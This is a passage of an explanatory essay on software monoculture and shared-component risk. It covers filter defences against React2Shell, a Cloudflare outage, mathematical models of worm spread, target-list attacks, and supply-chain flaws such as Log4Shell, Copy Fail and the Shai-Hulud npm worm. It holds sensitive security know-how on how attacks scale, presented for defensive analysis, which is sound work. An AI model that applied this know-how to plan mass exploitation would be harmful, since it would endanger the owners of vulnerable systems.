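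The filter blocked more than six million attempts in the following weeks, including 2.3 million in one 24-hour period. These counts alone don't show how well the filter worked, because they leave out the attacks that got through.

Vercel could detect some of the misses because it added a second defence inside the application. The exploit had to use a feature of JavaScript that turns text into running code, so Vercel disabled that feature while React was processing a request, after a trial found no legitimate application that used it there. This defence doesn't need to recognise the request, so it should stop and record an attack that gets past the filter and reaches this step. It alerts Vercel whenever something triggers it.

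This defence covers 96% of Vercel's traffic, and based on its records, Vercel called the filter "highly effective" against React2Shell. Vercel sells the filter, so it has an interest in that conclusion. It also didn't publish how many times the second defence was triggered, so outsiders can't calculate the filter's catch rate. The records can't include attacks on the remaining 4% of traffic, or any that came before Vercel installed the defence.

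Even so, this is better evidence than a count of blocked requests, because the second defence could have shown that the filter was failing. The filter probably stopped nearly all ordinary attacks, most of which would have reused published exploits. The bounty programme gave skilled researchers a strong incentive to get past the filter, and they found 20 ways through, even though it already had rules for this flaw. They reported them to Vercel, which an attacker would not have done. Neither Vercel nor Cloudflare presents filtering as a replacement for the patch.

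### What a hurried change can break

Responding quickly also has risks. On 5 December 2025, two days after the React2Shell announcement, Cloudflare accidentally made many of its customers' websites unavailable by making changes meant to protect them from the flaw. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of the web traffic it handles.

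Cloudflare's filter held the first 128 kilobytes of each request in memory for inspection, but Next.js accepted requests of up to one megabyte by default. Cloudflare began raising its limit to match, rolling out the change gradually to notice problems early.

An internal tool for testing filter rules didn't support the larger size, so engineers turned it off. They made this second change through a system that updates the whole network within seconds. On an older version of Cloudflare's software, the change exposed a programming mistake that had gone unnoticed for years. The program skipped the test rules but still tried to read their results, which didn't exist. It failed, and affected websites returned an error instead of a page.

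Only websites that used both the older software and Cloudflare's managed rules were affected, so the customers who lost service all had the extra protection. The change caused errors in a quarter of Cloudflare's traffic for 25 minutes, and may have harmed some of these customers more than a React2Shell attack would have, particularly those who didn't use React.

Cloudflare had a similar, longer outage on 18 November. It had promised to introduce such changes more gradually but had not finished the work. Slower releases would make outages less likely but would also lengthen the rule-writing period. Cloudflare also plans to make its filter fail open after certain internal errors, which would keep websites available but let some traffic through unchecked.

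### If an attacker had found React2Shell first

The defenders' head start depended on Davidson reporting the flaw. If an attacker had found it first and kept it secret, the providers would have had no reason to write a rule, and Vercel would not have known which JavaScript feature to disable. Generic rules might have caught a careless exploit, but the 20 bypasses of a filter with specific rules suggest that a patient attacker would have found a way past generic ones.

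The attacker would then have had to choose between using the exploit quietly against a few targets and using it against as many as possible before defenders noticed. Spies often prefer the first option. Criminals who demand money have to reveal themselves to their victims, so they can't keep an exploit secret for long. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, told Help Net Security in *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026) that these criminals' best option is therefore "rapid deployment".

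He was describing a real case from May 2026, in which criminals planned a wide-scale attack using a zero-day exploit they had probably developed with AI. Google says it may have prevented the attack by discovering the exploit first. If Google had not found it, the attackers could have reached many of their targets before anyone began writing a rule.

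## How one flaw compromises many identical machines

A single zero-day exploit is enough for a wide-scale attack only if many targets share the flaw. If 1,000 libraries run the catalogue with the page-zero flaw, the same request works on all of them. Machines that run the same software, and so share its flaws, form a monoculture. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole field of identical plants.

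### The argument against monoculture

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that the dominance of Microsoft Windows put whole societies at risk. It cites an estimate that Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. The trade association that published the report had warned regulators about Microsoft's market power since the 1990s, but it says the seven authors reached their conclusions independently.

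They thought a computer attack could threaten a whole society in only two ways. It could hit something unique and indispensable, such as air traffic control, or it could spread uncontrollably from machine to machine. A government can assign experts to guard a few unique systems, but it can't do that for every home and office computer. Attacks spread easily between these computers because nearly all of them have the same flaws, so an attacking program needs very little information about its next target.

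Spare equipment doesn't help against such an attack. If a worn-out disk stops the library's server, a second server can take over, because two disks seldom wear out on the same day. But if the page-zero exploit works on the first server, it also works on a second one running the same catalogue. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when supposedly separate parts fail from one shared cause.

Geer and colleagues recommended spreading the risk, as farmers do when they grow more than one crop. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the computers in a government or a critical industry, which they said "would moot monoculture risk". The farming analogy doesn't show whether 50% is low enough. That depends on how diversity affects how many machines an attacker can take over and how quickly.

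### How many machines fail together

Suppose an organisation has *N* machines, split evenly among *k* variants of its software. Each year, attackers have a chance *q* of finding a usable flaw in any given variant. If they find one, they take over every machine running that variant and no others. The model assumes that the variants fail independently, which may not be true of real products, especially if they share code.

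Let *X*<sub>j</sub> be 1 if attackers find a flaw in variant *j*, and 0 if they don't. The number of machines lost is:

*L* = (*N*/*k*)(*X*<sub>1</sub> + *X*<sub>2</sub> + … + *X*<sub>k</sub>)

Each *X*<sub>j</sub> has a mean of *q*, so the expected loss is (*N*/*k*) × *kq* = *Nq*, however many variants there are. What changes is the variance, the average squared distance from the expected loss. Each *X*<sub>j</sub> has variance *q*(1 − *q*), and the variances of independent quantities add up, so:

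Var(*L*) = (*N*/*k*)<sup>2</sup> × *kq*(1 − *q*) = *N*<sup>2</sup>*q*(1 − *q*)/*k*

With a million machines and a *q* of 1%, the expected loss is always 10,000 machines a year, but the likely outcomes are very different:

| Variants | Chance of losing any machines | Chance of losing at least half | Chance of losing all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1.99% | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 9.6% | About 1 in 41 million | 1 in 10<sup>20</sup> |

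An organisation that runs one software variant on all its machines loses either none of them or all of them. Splitting the machines evenly across ten variants makes it almost ten times as likely to lose some, but it usually loses only a tenth of them.

Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm the losses do. If each lost machine takes up one hour of a technician's time, diversity makes no difference on average. But harm often grows faster than the number of machines lost. When one hospital's computers fail, ambulances can take patients to another hospital, but not if every hospital's computers fail at once. If the harm grew with the square of the number of machines lost, moving from one variant to ten would reduce the expected harm by 89%.

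In other cases, the attacker needs to compromise only one machine. If every machine holds a copy of the same secret file, running ten software variants instead of one raises the chance of theft from 1% to 9.6%.

In this model, the 50% limit does less than Geer and colleagues claimed. Two variants make a total loss much less likely, but they double the chance of losing at least half the machines. A government that couldn't function with half its computers would be worse off with two variants than with one. The limit would also be hard to enforce, because there is no agreed measure of when a monoculture exists, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Risks Associated with IT Monoculture Needs Further Examination* points out.

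### How fast a worm spreads

A worm is a program that exploits a flaw to copy itself onto another machine, then attacks more machines from there. The simplest worms attack random internet addresses.

Let *V* be the number of vulnerable hosts (machines on the network), *I* the number already infected, *s* the number of addresses each infected host tries per second, and Ω the total number of addresses. A random address belongs to a vulnerable host that is not yet infected with probability (*V* − *I*)/Ω. The infected hosts together try *sI* addresses per second, so the number of infected hosts grows at the rate:

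d*I*/d*t* = (*s*/Ω) · *I* · (*V* − *I*)

At first *I* is tiny compared with *V*, so the rate is close to *KI*, where *K* = *sV*/Ω. This is exponential growth with a doubling time of (ln 2)/*K*. Growth slows once most vulnerable hosts are infected, because the worm keeps finding hosts it already controls. Starting from *I*<sub>0</sub> hosts, the number infected after time *t* is:

*I*(*t*) = *V* / (1 + (*V*/*I*<sub>0</sub> − 1)e<sup>−*Kt*</sup>)

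*How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) used an equivalent model to describe the Code Red worm of 2001. The model also fits the early growth of Slammer, a database-server worm that appeared in January 2003. About 75,000 hosts were vulnerable to Slammer, and each infected host at first tried about 4,000 addresses per second out of 2<sup>32</sup> (about 4.3 billion). *K* is then about 0.07 per second, which gives a doubling time of about 10 seconds.

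Because *K* is proportional to *V*, halving the number of vulnerable hosts doubles the doubling time. If the database servers had been split among several variants, each with its own flaws, the model predicts that a worm starting from one host would have spread as follows:

| Vulnerable hosts | Doubling time | Time to infect 95% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 75,000 (one variant) | 10 seconds | 3.4 minutes |
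| 37,500 (one of two) | 20 seconds | 6.4 minutes |
| 7,500 (one of ten) | 99 seconds | 28 minutes |

The 50% limit would have given defenders three more minutes. Even with ten variants, the worm would have finished in about half an hour, which is how long Vercel took at its fastest to respond to each new React2Shell bypass. Diversity can slow such a worm a great deal without giving people enough time to react. Its main benefit here is that 67,500 of the servers would not have been vulnerable to the exploit.

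### Code Red, Slammer and Witty

Three worms from the early 2000s are unusually well documented because researchers recorded the traffic the worms sent to unused blocks of internet addresses. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact those addresses, so worms that choose targets at random are easy to spot there.

| | Code Red (July 2001) | Slammer (January 2003) | Witty (March 2004) |
|---|---|---|---|
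| Software attacked | Microsoft's web server | Microsoft's database server | Firewall products from Internet Security Systems |
| Hosts infected | About 359,000 | At least 75,000 | About 12,000 |
| Time to infect most of them | Under 14 hours | 10 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Time since the patch came out | 23 days | About six months | One day |

None of the three used a zero-day. Installing the patch protected a machine, so *V* included only unpatched machines. With a zero-day, *V* would have included every copy of the software that the worm could reach.

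Code Red exploited a buffer overrun. Its first version spread slowly because a programming mistake made every copy try the same addresses in the same order. A corrected version appeared on 19 July and infected up to 2,000 hosts a minute at its peak, according to *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and Brown. Many infected machines became inactive in the evening, although people don't usually switch off web servers at night. The researchers suspected that these machines were office computers whose users didn't know they were running a web server. A monoculture can therefore be larger than users realise, because their computers may run software by default that they never chose.

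Staniford and colleagues estimated that each host infected with Code Red initially found about 1.8 others per hour, but only 0.7 when the worm became active again on 1 August. If nothing else had changed, that drop would mean there were about 60% fewer vulnerable hosts. But Moore and colleagues surveyed the infected machines and found that only 32% had the patch before the worm returned. They also counted about 275,000 infected addresses on the first day of the new outbreak, so something besides patching probably slowed the worm.

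Slammer was much faster because it fitted into a single 404-byte packet, which it could send as fast as its host's connection allowed. Code Red had to wait for a reply from each address it tried, and tried about 11 per second. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that within about three minutes Slammer was trying 55 million addresses per second worldwide. By then it was clogging the networks it spread through, so it took longer to infect most hosts than the model predicts. It carried no code meant to do damage, but its traffic disrupted cash machines, airline flights and an emergency call centre.

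*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports a measured doubling time of 8.5 seconds, give or take one. This probably doesn't measure the same thing as the model's 10 seconds, because the paper also estimates that each infected host found about seven others per minute, or one every 8.6 seconds. At that rate the infected population would double in only 5.9 seconds, since new hosts start infecting others immediately. The model would match this if there were 125,000 vulnerable hosts. That is possible, since 75,000 is a minimum, but a higher scan rate could also explain the gap. For Code Red, the model errs in the other direction, predicting 3.3 new infections per host per hour instead of 1.8. The model therefore gives a fair idea of a worm's speed, but its results could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

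Slammer was an ideal target for a network filter because it was easy to recognise and used a port that few important services needed. Administrators could block that port with little disruption, and many did so within an hour. This relieved the networks, but Moore and colleagues found that it did not limit the spread, because nearly every vulnerable host was already infected. If the worm had attacked web servers on their usual port, blocking that port might have done more harm than the worm.

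### The worm that attacked a firewall

About one address in 358,000 belonged to a host vulnerable to Witty, compared with one in 57,000 for Slammer. Shannon and Moore (2004) note in *The Spread of the Witty Worm* that before Witty, users of less common software had considered themselves fairly safe from such attacks. Witty still reached most of its 12,000 victims in 45 minutes and repeatedly overwrote random parts of their disks.

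Witty also had a head start, infecting 110 hosts in its first ten seconds and 160 within thirty. Random scanning could not have found so many so soon. Shannon and Moore concluded that the attacker had either prepared a list of targets or already controlled those machines. Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005), in *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*, later reconstructed the worm's behaviour from the random numbers it had used. They found that 110 of the early victims belonged to a single US military site and were running the ordinary worm, which suggests that the attacker used a list. At Witty's peak average of 970 packets per second, the model predicts 95% infection in about 45 minutes from 160 hosts, compared with about 76 minutes from one.

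The flaw was in security software that the victims had all installed. These firewall products inspected certain chat messages for signs of attack, even if no program on the machine was waiting for one, and the inspection code had a buffer overrun. Some products that monitored a whole network could become infected by inspecting a packet on its way to another machine. A filter has to read traffic from strangers, so a flaw in the code that reads it can expose machines that would otherwise have ignored the packet.

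The Witty worm appeared the day after the flaw and its fix became public. Its victims were more careful than most computer users, but few people install an update within a day. Shannon and Moore concluded that relying on users to apply patches had "failed spectacularly".

### What a list of targets changes

Rare software slows a random-scanning worm because most of the addresses it tries are useless. An attacker with a list of vulnerable machines doesn't waste those attempts. If the list includes every vulnerable host, its length *A* replaces Ω in the model, and *K* becomes *sV*/*A*. If it contains only vulnerable hosts, *A* equals *V* and *K* equals *s*, so the number of vulnerable hosts no longer affects the initial growth rate.

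Listing the machines to attack takes work, but a single scan of the internet can find a million as easily as a thousand. Staniford and colleagues calculated in 2002 that one fast connection could check every address for a particular service in roughly two hours. An attacker can scan before knowing of any flaw and keep the list until an exploit turns up. Some of the addresses will be out of date by then, but most will probably still work. Surveys of which websites ran which software were already public in 2002.

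With such a list, a worm could spread faster than any person could respond. Staniford and colleagues first estimated that the worm could infect nearly all vulnerable servers on the internet in under 30 seconds. In *The Top Speed of Flash Worms* (2004), Staniford, Moore and colleagues said they had "grossly over-estimated" the time. In their simulation, a worm like Slammer with a complete list reached 95% of a million hosts in 510 milliseconds.

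An attacker with a list also doesn't need a worm. The attacker can send the exploit to each address from a few machines and keep control of the whole operation. At one request per second, reaching all 1,000 libraries would take about 17 minutes. A filter that bans a sender after several suspicious requests wouldn't help, because each library receives only one. A company that filters traffic for many of the libraries might notice the same request arriving at all of them, but only if it had some reason to find a request for page zero odd.

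This method is slower than a fast worm but has practical advantages. Worms are noisy, and their creators can't easily correct mistakes after releasing them, as Code Red's first version showed. In 2004, Shannon and Moore already considered botnets (networks of hijacked computers that an attacker controls remotely) more dangerous than worms, because botnets were stealthier and their operators could change what the botnets did.

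Much of today's mass exploitation seems to rely on scanning of this kind. After React2Shell was announced, many senders quickly tried the flaw across the web, though some were security scanners. The OpenEMR attacks are better evidence about rare software, because OpenEMR is a specialised product and attackers still reached VulnCheck's decoys within a day.

Lists therefore weaken the argument that diversity slows an attack, but they don't change how many machines fail together. Even with a perfect list, an exploit for one of ten independent variants works on only a tenth of the machines.

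### Popularity and uniformity

Some of the risk of common software comes from its popularity. According to the blog Freedom to Tinker (2004), a common product attracts more attackers because there is more to gain from breaking into it, and attacks on it spread faster because more of the machines they reach are vulnerable. In *Monoculture*, an exchange with Aucsmith (2003), Geer similarly wrote that Microsoft's near-monopoly on the desktop attracted nearly all of the attacks.

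If popularity attracts attackers, *q* depends on a product's market share. If ten equally common products each receive a tenth of the attackers' attention, and this reduces *q* for each from 1% to 0.1%, the expected loss falls from 10,000 machines to 1,000. In that case, diversity reduces the average loss as well as the worst one.

The Witty worm attacked a rare product, which is evidence against relying on rarity for protection, although its author may have had a particular reason to attack the product's maker. Kumar and colleagues speculated that the author was an insider, because the worm appeared so quickly and the author seemed to know so much about one customer. Attackers may also turn to rare products more often as scanning and writing exploits become easier.

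Freedom to Tinker also explains why people might choose too much uniformity. A library that adopts the most popular catalogue can weigh the extra risk to itself against the benefits of compatibility. But its choice also makes that catalogue a slightly better target, and it has no reason to consider the added risk to every other library using it. The market may still reach the right amount of uniformity if the benefits of compatibility are large enough.

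### What diversity costs

Bruce Schneier co-wrote *CyberInsecurity*, but by 2010 he had doubts about its argument. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, he pointed out that computers running the same operating system still differ in their settings, patches, firewalls and antivirus programs. The Storm worm reached only 1 to 10 million of more than a billion possible victims.

Such differences reduce *V*, but they may not help much against a zero-day, because nobody has the patch yet and the firewalls and antivirus programs may not recognise the exploit. Slammer reached only some of the machines that ran the affected software, but it infected more than 90% of the vulnerable ones. Even if only 0.1% of a billion machines are vulnerable, an attacker can still take over a million.

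Schneier's point about cost is harder to answer. A company that runs two operating systems needs staff who understand both, and one system secured by experts may be safer than two set up by less expert staff. Aucsmith had made a similar argument in the 2003 exchange, using the example of airlines, which buy few types of aircraft to save on maintenance even though a design fault could ground the whole fleet.

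There may also be too few products to choose from. Bradner (2004) calculated that an organisation using operating systems from ten vendors that shared no code would have only about 10% of its machines at risk from any one flaw, but thought finding more than three such vendors would be nearly impossible. Schneier considered two variants little better than one. In the correlated-loss model, that is true for an organisation worried about losing half its machines, but not for one worried about losing them all.

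The strongest case for standardisation came from a workshop on a US Air Force plan to give its desktop computers nearly identical software. The report, by Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, appears in Schneider (2008), *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*. It considers three types of attack:

| Type of attack | What it exploits | Effect of identical software |
|---|---|---|
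| Configuration | Mistakes in how someone set up a machine | Helps defenders, because experts can prepare one secure setup for everyone |
| Technology | Flaws in the software itself | Helps attackers, because one exploit works everywhere |
| Trust | Machines that trust each other too much | Helps defenders, because a mixed network gives attackers more ways in |

The last row covers the case where an attacker needs only one machine. If the library's computers all accept commands from each other, an attacker who takes over any of them can reach the rest. Running ten different systems then gives the attacker ten chances to find a first flaw. Limiting what the machines may do to each other would remove much of this disadvantage.

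Birman and Schneider thought that configuration attacks were probably the most common, so the Air Force should go ahead with a monoculture, but the workshop had no data on how common each type was. They also expected attackers to switch to software flaws once configuration mistakes became rare, and advised the Air Force to prepare by using tools that automatically vary each copy of a program. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) concluded that a monoculture combined with such automated diversity was "a very sensible defense". Every machine would still have the same programs and settings, but some exploits would be less likely to work on all of them.

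Geer, too, accepted in ACM Queue that there are advantages both to making all computers alike and to making them all different.

### One product, one patch

A monoculture also lets defenders concentrate their work. If everyone uses the same product, its maker can afford more security staff, outside researchers have more reason to examine it, and one patch or filter rule can protect everyone. Before the React2Shell announcement, Vercel had to coordinate protection for only one flaw, whereas if the same websites had used ten different toolkits, researchers would have had to find and fix flaws in all ten.

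In the model, concentrated work lowers *q*. If it halves the chance of a usable flaw, from 1% for each of ten products to 0.5% for a single one, the expected loss falls from 10,000 machines to 5,000, so the monoculture is better on average. But it still has a 0.5% chance each year of losing all million machines, or about 5% over ten years, while the ten products almost never fail together. An organisation that could recover from losing everything might reasonably prefer the monoculture, but it is probably the wrong choice for a country's hospitals.

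A shared patch also protects only the owners who install it, and nobody can install one while a zero-day is still hidden. Moore and colleagues found that the patched share of machines that Code Red had infected rose by only about 1.5 percentage points a day in late July 2001, despite heavy news coverage. That share doubled from 32% to 64% only after the worm started spreading again.

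## Shared components beneath different products

Splitting machines among several products limits the damage from one flaw only if the products fail independently. Often they don't, because their makers built them from the same parts. Suppose the library's catalogue, loan machines and room-booking system come from three unconnected companies. If all three programs use the same free component to read dates, a flaw in that component affects all three, and the library may not know that the component exists.

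A small shared risk can remove much of the protection that diversity gives. Take the earlier model of a million machines split evenly among *k* = 10 variants. Suppose each variant has a chance *q* = 0.9% per year of a usable flaw in its own code, and all ten share a component with a chance *s* = 0.1%. The chance of losing every machine is:

P(all) = *s* + (1 − *s*)*q*<sup>*k*</sup>

Adding variants can never bring the chance of losing every machine below *s*. Each machine still faces a risk of about 1% per year, but the chance of losing all million is now about one in 1,000 instead of one in 10<sup>20</sup>.

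Different products can fail together by three routes:

| Route | What connects the products | One flaw repeated, or a cascade? |
|---|---|---|
| Copied component | Their makers built in the same component | One flaw repeated |
| Dependency chain | They use components that in turn use the flawed one | One flaw repeated, but harder to find and repair |
| Trust | They accept updates, logins or new code from a source that an attacker controls | A cascade, if each compromise opens the way to the next |

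In a cascade, the second victim would have been safe if nobody had compromised the first, so stopping the attack early protects everyone further along. The library's three programs don't form a cascade, because each has the flawed date reader whether or not anyone attacks the others. Fixing the catalogue therefore does nothing to protect the loan machines.

### Heartbleed, one component in rival products

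Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library, could expose passwords and the secret keys that prove a website's identity. Many sites patched within hours of the announcement, before anyone had counted the vulnerable ones. *The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, therefore estimates a range for how many of the million most popular websites had been vulnerable.

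About 60% of the encrypted sites supported the feature that contained the flaw, and 91% of those ran server software known to be affected, so at most about 55% were vulnerable. The lower limit, about 24%, comes from an earlier survey in which 32.6% of sites supported newer encryption versions that OpenSSL had introduced together with the faulty feature, and 72.7% of those ran affected software.

The competing web servers Apache and Nginx were both affected because they used OpenSSL. Researchers also identified 74 kinds of vulnerable device and software package, including firewalls, printers, security cameras and a till system for pizza restaurants. Microsoft's web server doesn't use OpenSSL and was not vulnerable, but a few sites that ran it were exposed because they had put another product in front of it to handle encryption.

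Heartbleed affected so many products that it was hard to warn every maker in advance. Cloudflare learned of it early enough to patch a week before the announcement. Red Hat and Debian, which distribute versions of Linux, had less than a day's notice. Cisco, which had some vulnerable products, found out when the public did. Vercel could organise its preparation for React2Shell more easily because a few large providers could protect many of the affected websites.

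All 100 of the most popular websites had patched within two days. Among encrypted sites in the top million, the vulnerable share fell from 11.5% two days after the announcement to 3.1% almost two months later, with little change after the first two weeks. The researchers then wrote to the owners of servers that were still vulnerable. Owners they had contacted patched at a rate 47% higher than owners they had not yet contacted. Some owners had probably not realised they were affected.

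Patching also didn't make stolen keys useless. Only 10% of the sites still vulnerable after two days replaced their certificates within the next month, and 14% of those kept the same secret key, so an attacker who had already copied it could have gone on using it.

### Log4Shell and dependency chains

A product can also contain a component that its programmers never chose. Suppose the catalogue's programmers add a report-printing package, which is a ready-made piece of software. That package uses another one for laying out tables, which uses the date reader. The report printer is a direct dependency of the catalogue, and the other two are indirect dependencies. The programmers may know only about the report printer, but a flaw in the date reader could still expose the catalogue to attack.

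Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021, showed how far such chains can reach. It was in log4j, a package that Java programs use to record events. When log4j recorded a message containing certain text, it could fetch and run an attacker's code. Attackers could supply that text because programs often record what strangers send them, such as search terms.

The log4j flaw affected just over 17,000 packages in Maven Central, the main public collection of Java packages. Google (2021) first counted 35,863 because it included two parts of log4j, only one of which turned out to have the flaw. The corrected figure is about 4% of the collection, which is unusually high, since the median flaw that Google had records for affected less than 0.1%.

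In the first count, only about 7,000 packages, a fifth of those affected, depended on log4j directly. For more than 80%, log4j was more than one level down the chain of dependencies, commonly five levels and sometimes nine. The correction may have changed these proportions, but most of the affected developers had probably not chosen log4j themselves.

More recent studies have found the same pattern across many flaws. *The Ripple Effect of Vulnerabilities in Maven Central* (Ul Haq, Wang and Allison, 2025) examined about four million releases of Java packages. About 1% had a known flaw in their own code, while 46.8% had one only in their dependencies. On average, about 18,000 releases depended directly on a package with a flaw of its own, and about 143,000 depended on it at the next level. The most widely used packages had slightly more known flaws than the least used ones, perhaps because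 more people examine them.

The figures for npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages, are lower but still high. In *Original Sin of npm*, Robinson, Ikram and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,077,946 packages and found that 21.6% had at least one known flaw somewhere in their dependencies. The sample contained about 2.15 million cases of a package inheriting a flaw, but only 1,515 different flaws. Half of the cases came from 23 flaws, an average of roughly 47,000 each.

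These percentages overstate how many programs an attacker could compromise through known flaws, because a program may include a flawed package without ever running the faulty part. *Out of Sight, Still at Risk* (Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which 57% of indirect dependencies in Java programs were unnecessary. But the studies cover only known flaws. A zero-day in one of the packages that nearly everything uses would affect just as many programs, and nobody could count them until the flaw was disclosed.

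### Why deeper flaws take longer to repair

When the date reader's author publishes a fix, it reaches the catalogue only if the table package includes the fixed date reader, the report printer includes the new table package, and the catalogue includes the new report printer. The library can then install the corrected catalogue. If each step takes two months on average, the fix takes an average of six months to reach the catalogue.

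Przymus and colleagues measured this delay for 2,676 known flaws in over 132,000 Java projects. In their results, level 0 is the flawed package, level 1 is a package that uses it directly, and so on.

| Level | Mean days from publication of the flaw to a fix | Median | Mean days for that level alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 215 | 65 | 146 |
| 1 | 429 | 140 | 93 |
| 5 | 1,145 | 676 | 78 |
| 10 | 2,075 | 1,822 | 59 |

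Each extra level adds about 190 days to the mean. Przymus and colleagues attribute this to delays accumulating along the chain, because no single level is especially slow. But the single-level means for levels 0 to 10 add up to only 915 days, less than half of the 2,075. They are measured from a package's last faulty release, so they probably leave out long periods when maintainers kept publishing versions that still used the flawed component. If so, some of the delay comes from maintainers who could have adopted a fix and didn't.

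Maintainers respond faster to serious flaws. *Tracing Vulnerabilities in Maven* (Yang-Smith and Abdellatif, 2025) examined Java flaws that became public before a patch existed. Maintainers took 151 days to patch low-severity flaws and 78 days to patch critical ones. Attackers may begin within hours, so even 78 days gives them a long time to exploit a flaw.

The delay also depends on how developers specify the packages they need. Java developers usually name an exact version, so somebody has to update the version number at each level before a fix can reach the next. JavaScript developers often accept any version within a range, and their tools choose the newest one in that range whenever they rebuild the program. A fix can therefore pass through several levels at once, without each maintainer making a change.

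Java developers can sometimes take a shortcut too. An exact version is only a default, and a version named closer to the top of the chain overrides it. The catalogue's maker could therefore name the patched version of the date reader without waiting for the other two packages to update. This works only if the maker knows the date reader is there and the packages in between are compatible with the new version.

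### Copy Fail, one kernel beneath many systems

Companies and volunteers package Linux in many versions, called distributions. These differ in their tools, settings and support, but all use the Linux kernel, the core program that controls the hardware and limits what other programs can do. An organisation that runs Ubuntu on half its servers and Red Hat on the rest may still be exposed to the same kernel flaws on all of them.

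Copy Fail, which became public on 29 April 2026, was such a flaw. It let anyone with an ordinary account on a machine gain administrator rights. Taeyang Lee of the security company Theori found it with the help of an AI tool that analyses source code, according to CERT/CC's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026). UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* reports that a single published program reliably gave administrator rights across the systems tested.

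The distributors confirmed that their products were vulnerable. *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (Stanescu, 2026) lists every Ubuntu release before 26.04 as affected, though some older kernels in those releases were not. SUSE told CERT/CC that both of its distributions had the flaw and had received fixes. CERT/CC gives 4.17 as the first affected kernel version, but Ubuntu also lists 4.15 kernels as vulnerable, so an owner who relied on CERT/CC's number could have missed vulnerable machines.

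The fix also had to pass from the kernel's maintainers through the distributions before it reached users. Lee's team reported the flaw on 23 March, and the maintainers added a fix to the main source code on 1 April. When the flaw became public four weeks later, no distribution had shipped a corrected kernel, according to CERT-EU's *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel (“Copy Fail”)* (2026). Red Hat learned of the flaw on 22 April, rated it as moderate, and sped up its work only after the exploit appeared, according to its *RHSB-2026-002 Cryptographic Subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026). Its first fix came out on 4 May. Owners who relied on packaged updates were therefore exposed to a public exploit for several days, although the main source code had already been fixed.

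An attacker must already be able to run programs on a machine to use Copy Fail, so it could not spread across the internet by itself. But if an attacker took over the library's catalogue program through some other flaw, Copy Fail could give them control of the whole server. That second step happens inside the machine, where a network filter has no traffic to inspect.

The attacker's reach then depended on what shared the kernel. Suppose a hosting company runs the catalogues of 20 libraries on one computer. If it uses containers, which separate programs but run them all on one kernel, the attacker might get from one catalogue to the other 19. Ubuntu's advisory warned of this, though nobody had yet published an exploit that did it. If the company gives each library a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel, the attacker gains control of only the virtual machine they broke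 into. CERT/CC states that Copy Fail cannot be used directly to break out of a virtual machine. The other 19 may have the same flaw, but the attacker has to break into each separately.

### A worm that spread through publishing rights

In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm by using developers' rights to publish packages, so it didn't need a flaw in the packages it infected. GitHub, the code-hosting company that owns npm, traced the attack to one maintainer's compromised account, according to The Record's *CISA urges orgs to review software after ‘Shai-Hulud’ supply chain compromise*.

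When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched their computer for passwords and access keys. It posted what it found to GitHub and used any npm credentials to log in as that developer. It then added itself to the developer's other packages and released them as new versions, which infected other developers who installed them.

Krebs on Security (2025) counted at least 187 infected packages on 16 September, including some from CrowdStrike, a large security company. A week later, CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) reported more than 500. The worm later returned on a larger scale, and ITPro's *Shai-Hulud malware is back with a vengeance* reports more than 700 packages and 19,000 GitHub repositories (folders for storing code). These figures don't show how many people installed an infected version.

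This was a true cascade, because each theft of credentials made the next infections possible. Its growth depends on *R*, the average number of new developers whose publishing rights the worm steals through each compromised developer. Suppose each developer publishes five packages, and an average of 0.4 other developers with stealable credentials install each package before npm removes it. Then *R* = 5 × 0.4 = 2, and the number of new victims doubles at each step, reaching 1,024 at the tenth. If faster removal cuts the 0.4 to 0.1, *R* falls to 0.5, and the worm compromises on average only 1/(1 − *R*) = 2 developers in total, including the first.

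Defenders can therefore stop a cascade by bringing *R* below one, even if they don't find every infected machine. CISA advised developers to replace their credentials and require a second proof of identity that an attacker can't easily steal. Neither measure would have helped against Heartbleed, where each server was vulnerable on its own.

CISA also recommended blocking connections to a web service where the worm sent stolen credentials. An egress filter can do that, but the worm also used GitHub and npm, which developers need to reach for their work.

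CISA also recommended keeping packages at exact versions published before 16 September. The same practice slows repairs in Java. A program that accepts new versions automatically receives security fixes quickly, but it receives versions published by a worm just as quickly. Developers could wait a few days before accepting any new version, which would give others time to notice a malicious one, but they would also wait for urgent fixes.

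### When the shared component is a defence

Security products are shared components too, because many organisations install the same few. These products often have wide access to an organisation's networks and computers. The Witty worm spread through such products as early as 2004. Security and networking products accounted for nearly half of the enterprise zero-days that Charrier and colleagues counted for 2025. They found 14 zero-days in devices at the edge of a network, and think the true number is probably higher. Just over half of the zero-days they attributed to state-sponsored spies were in edge devices and security appliances. Many of the flaws were basic, such as failing to check input or permissions.

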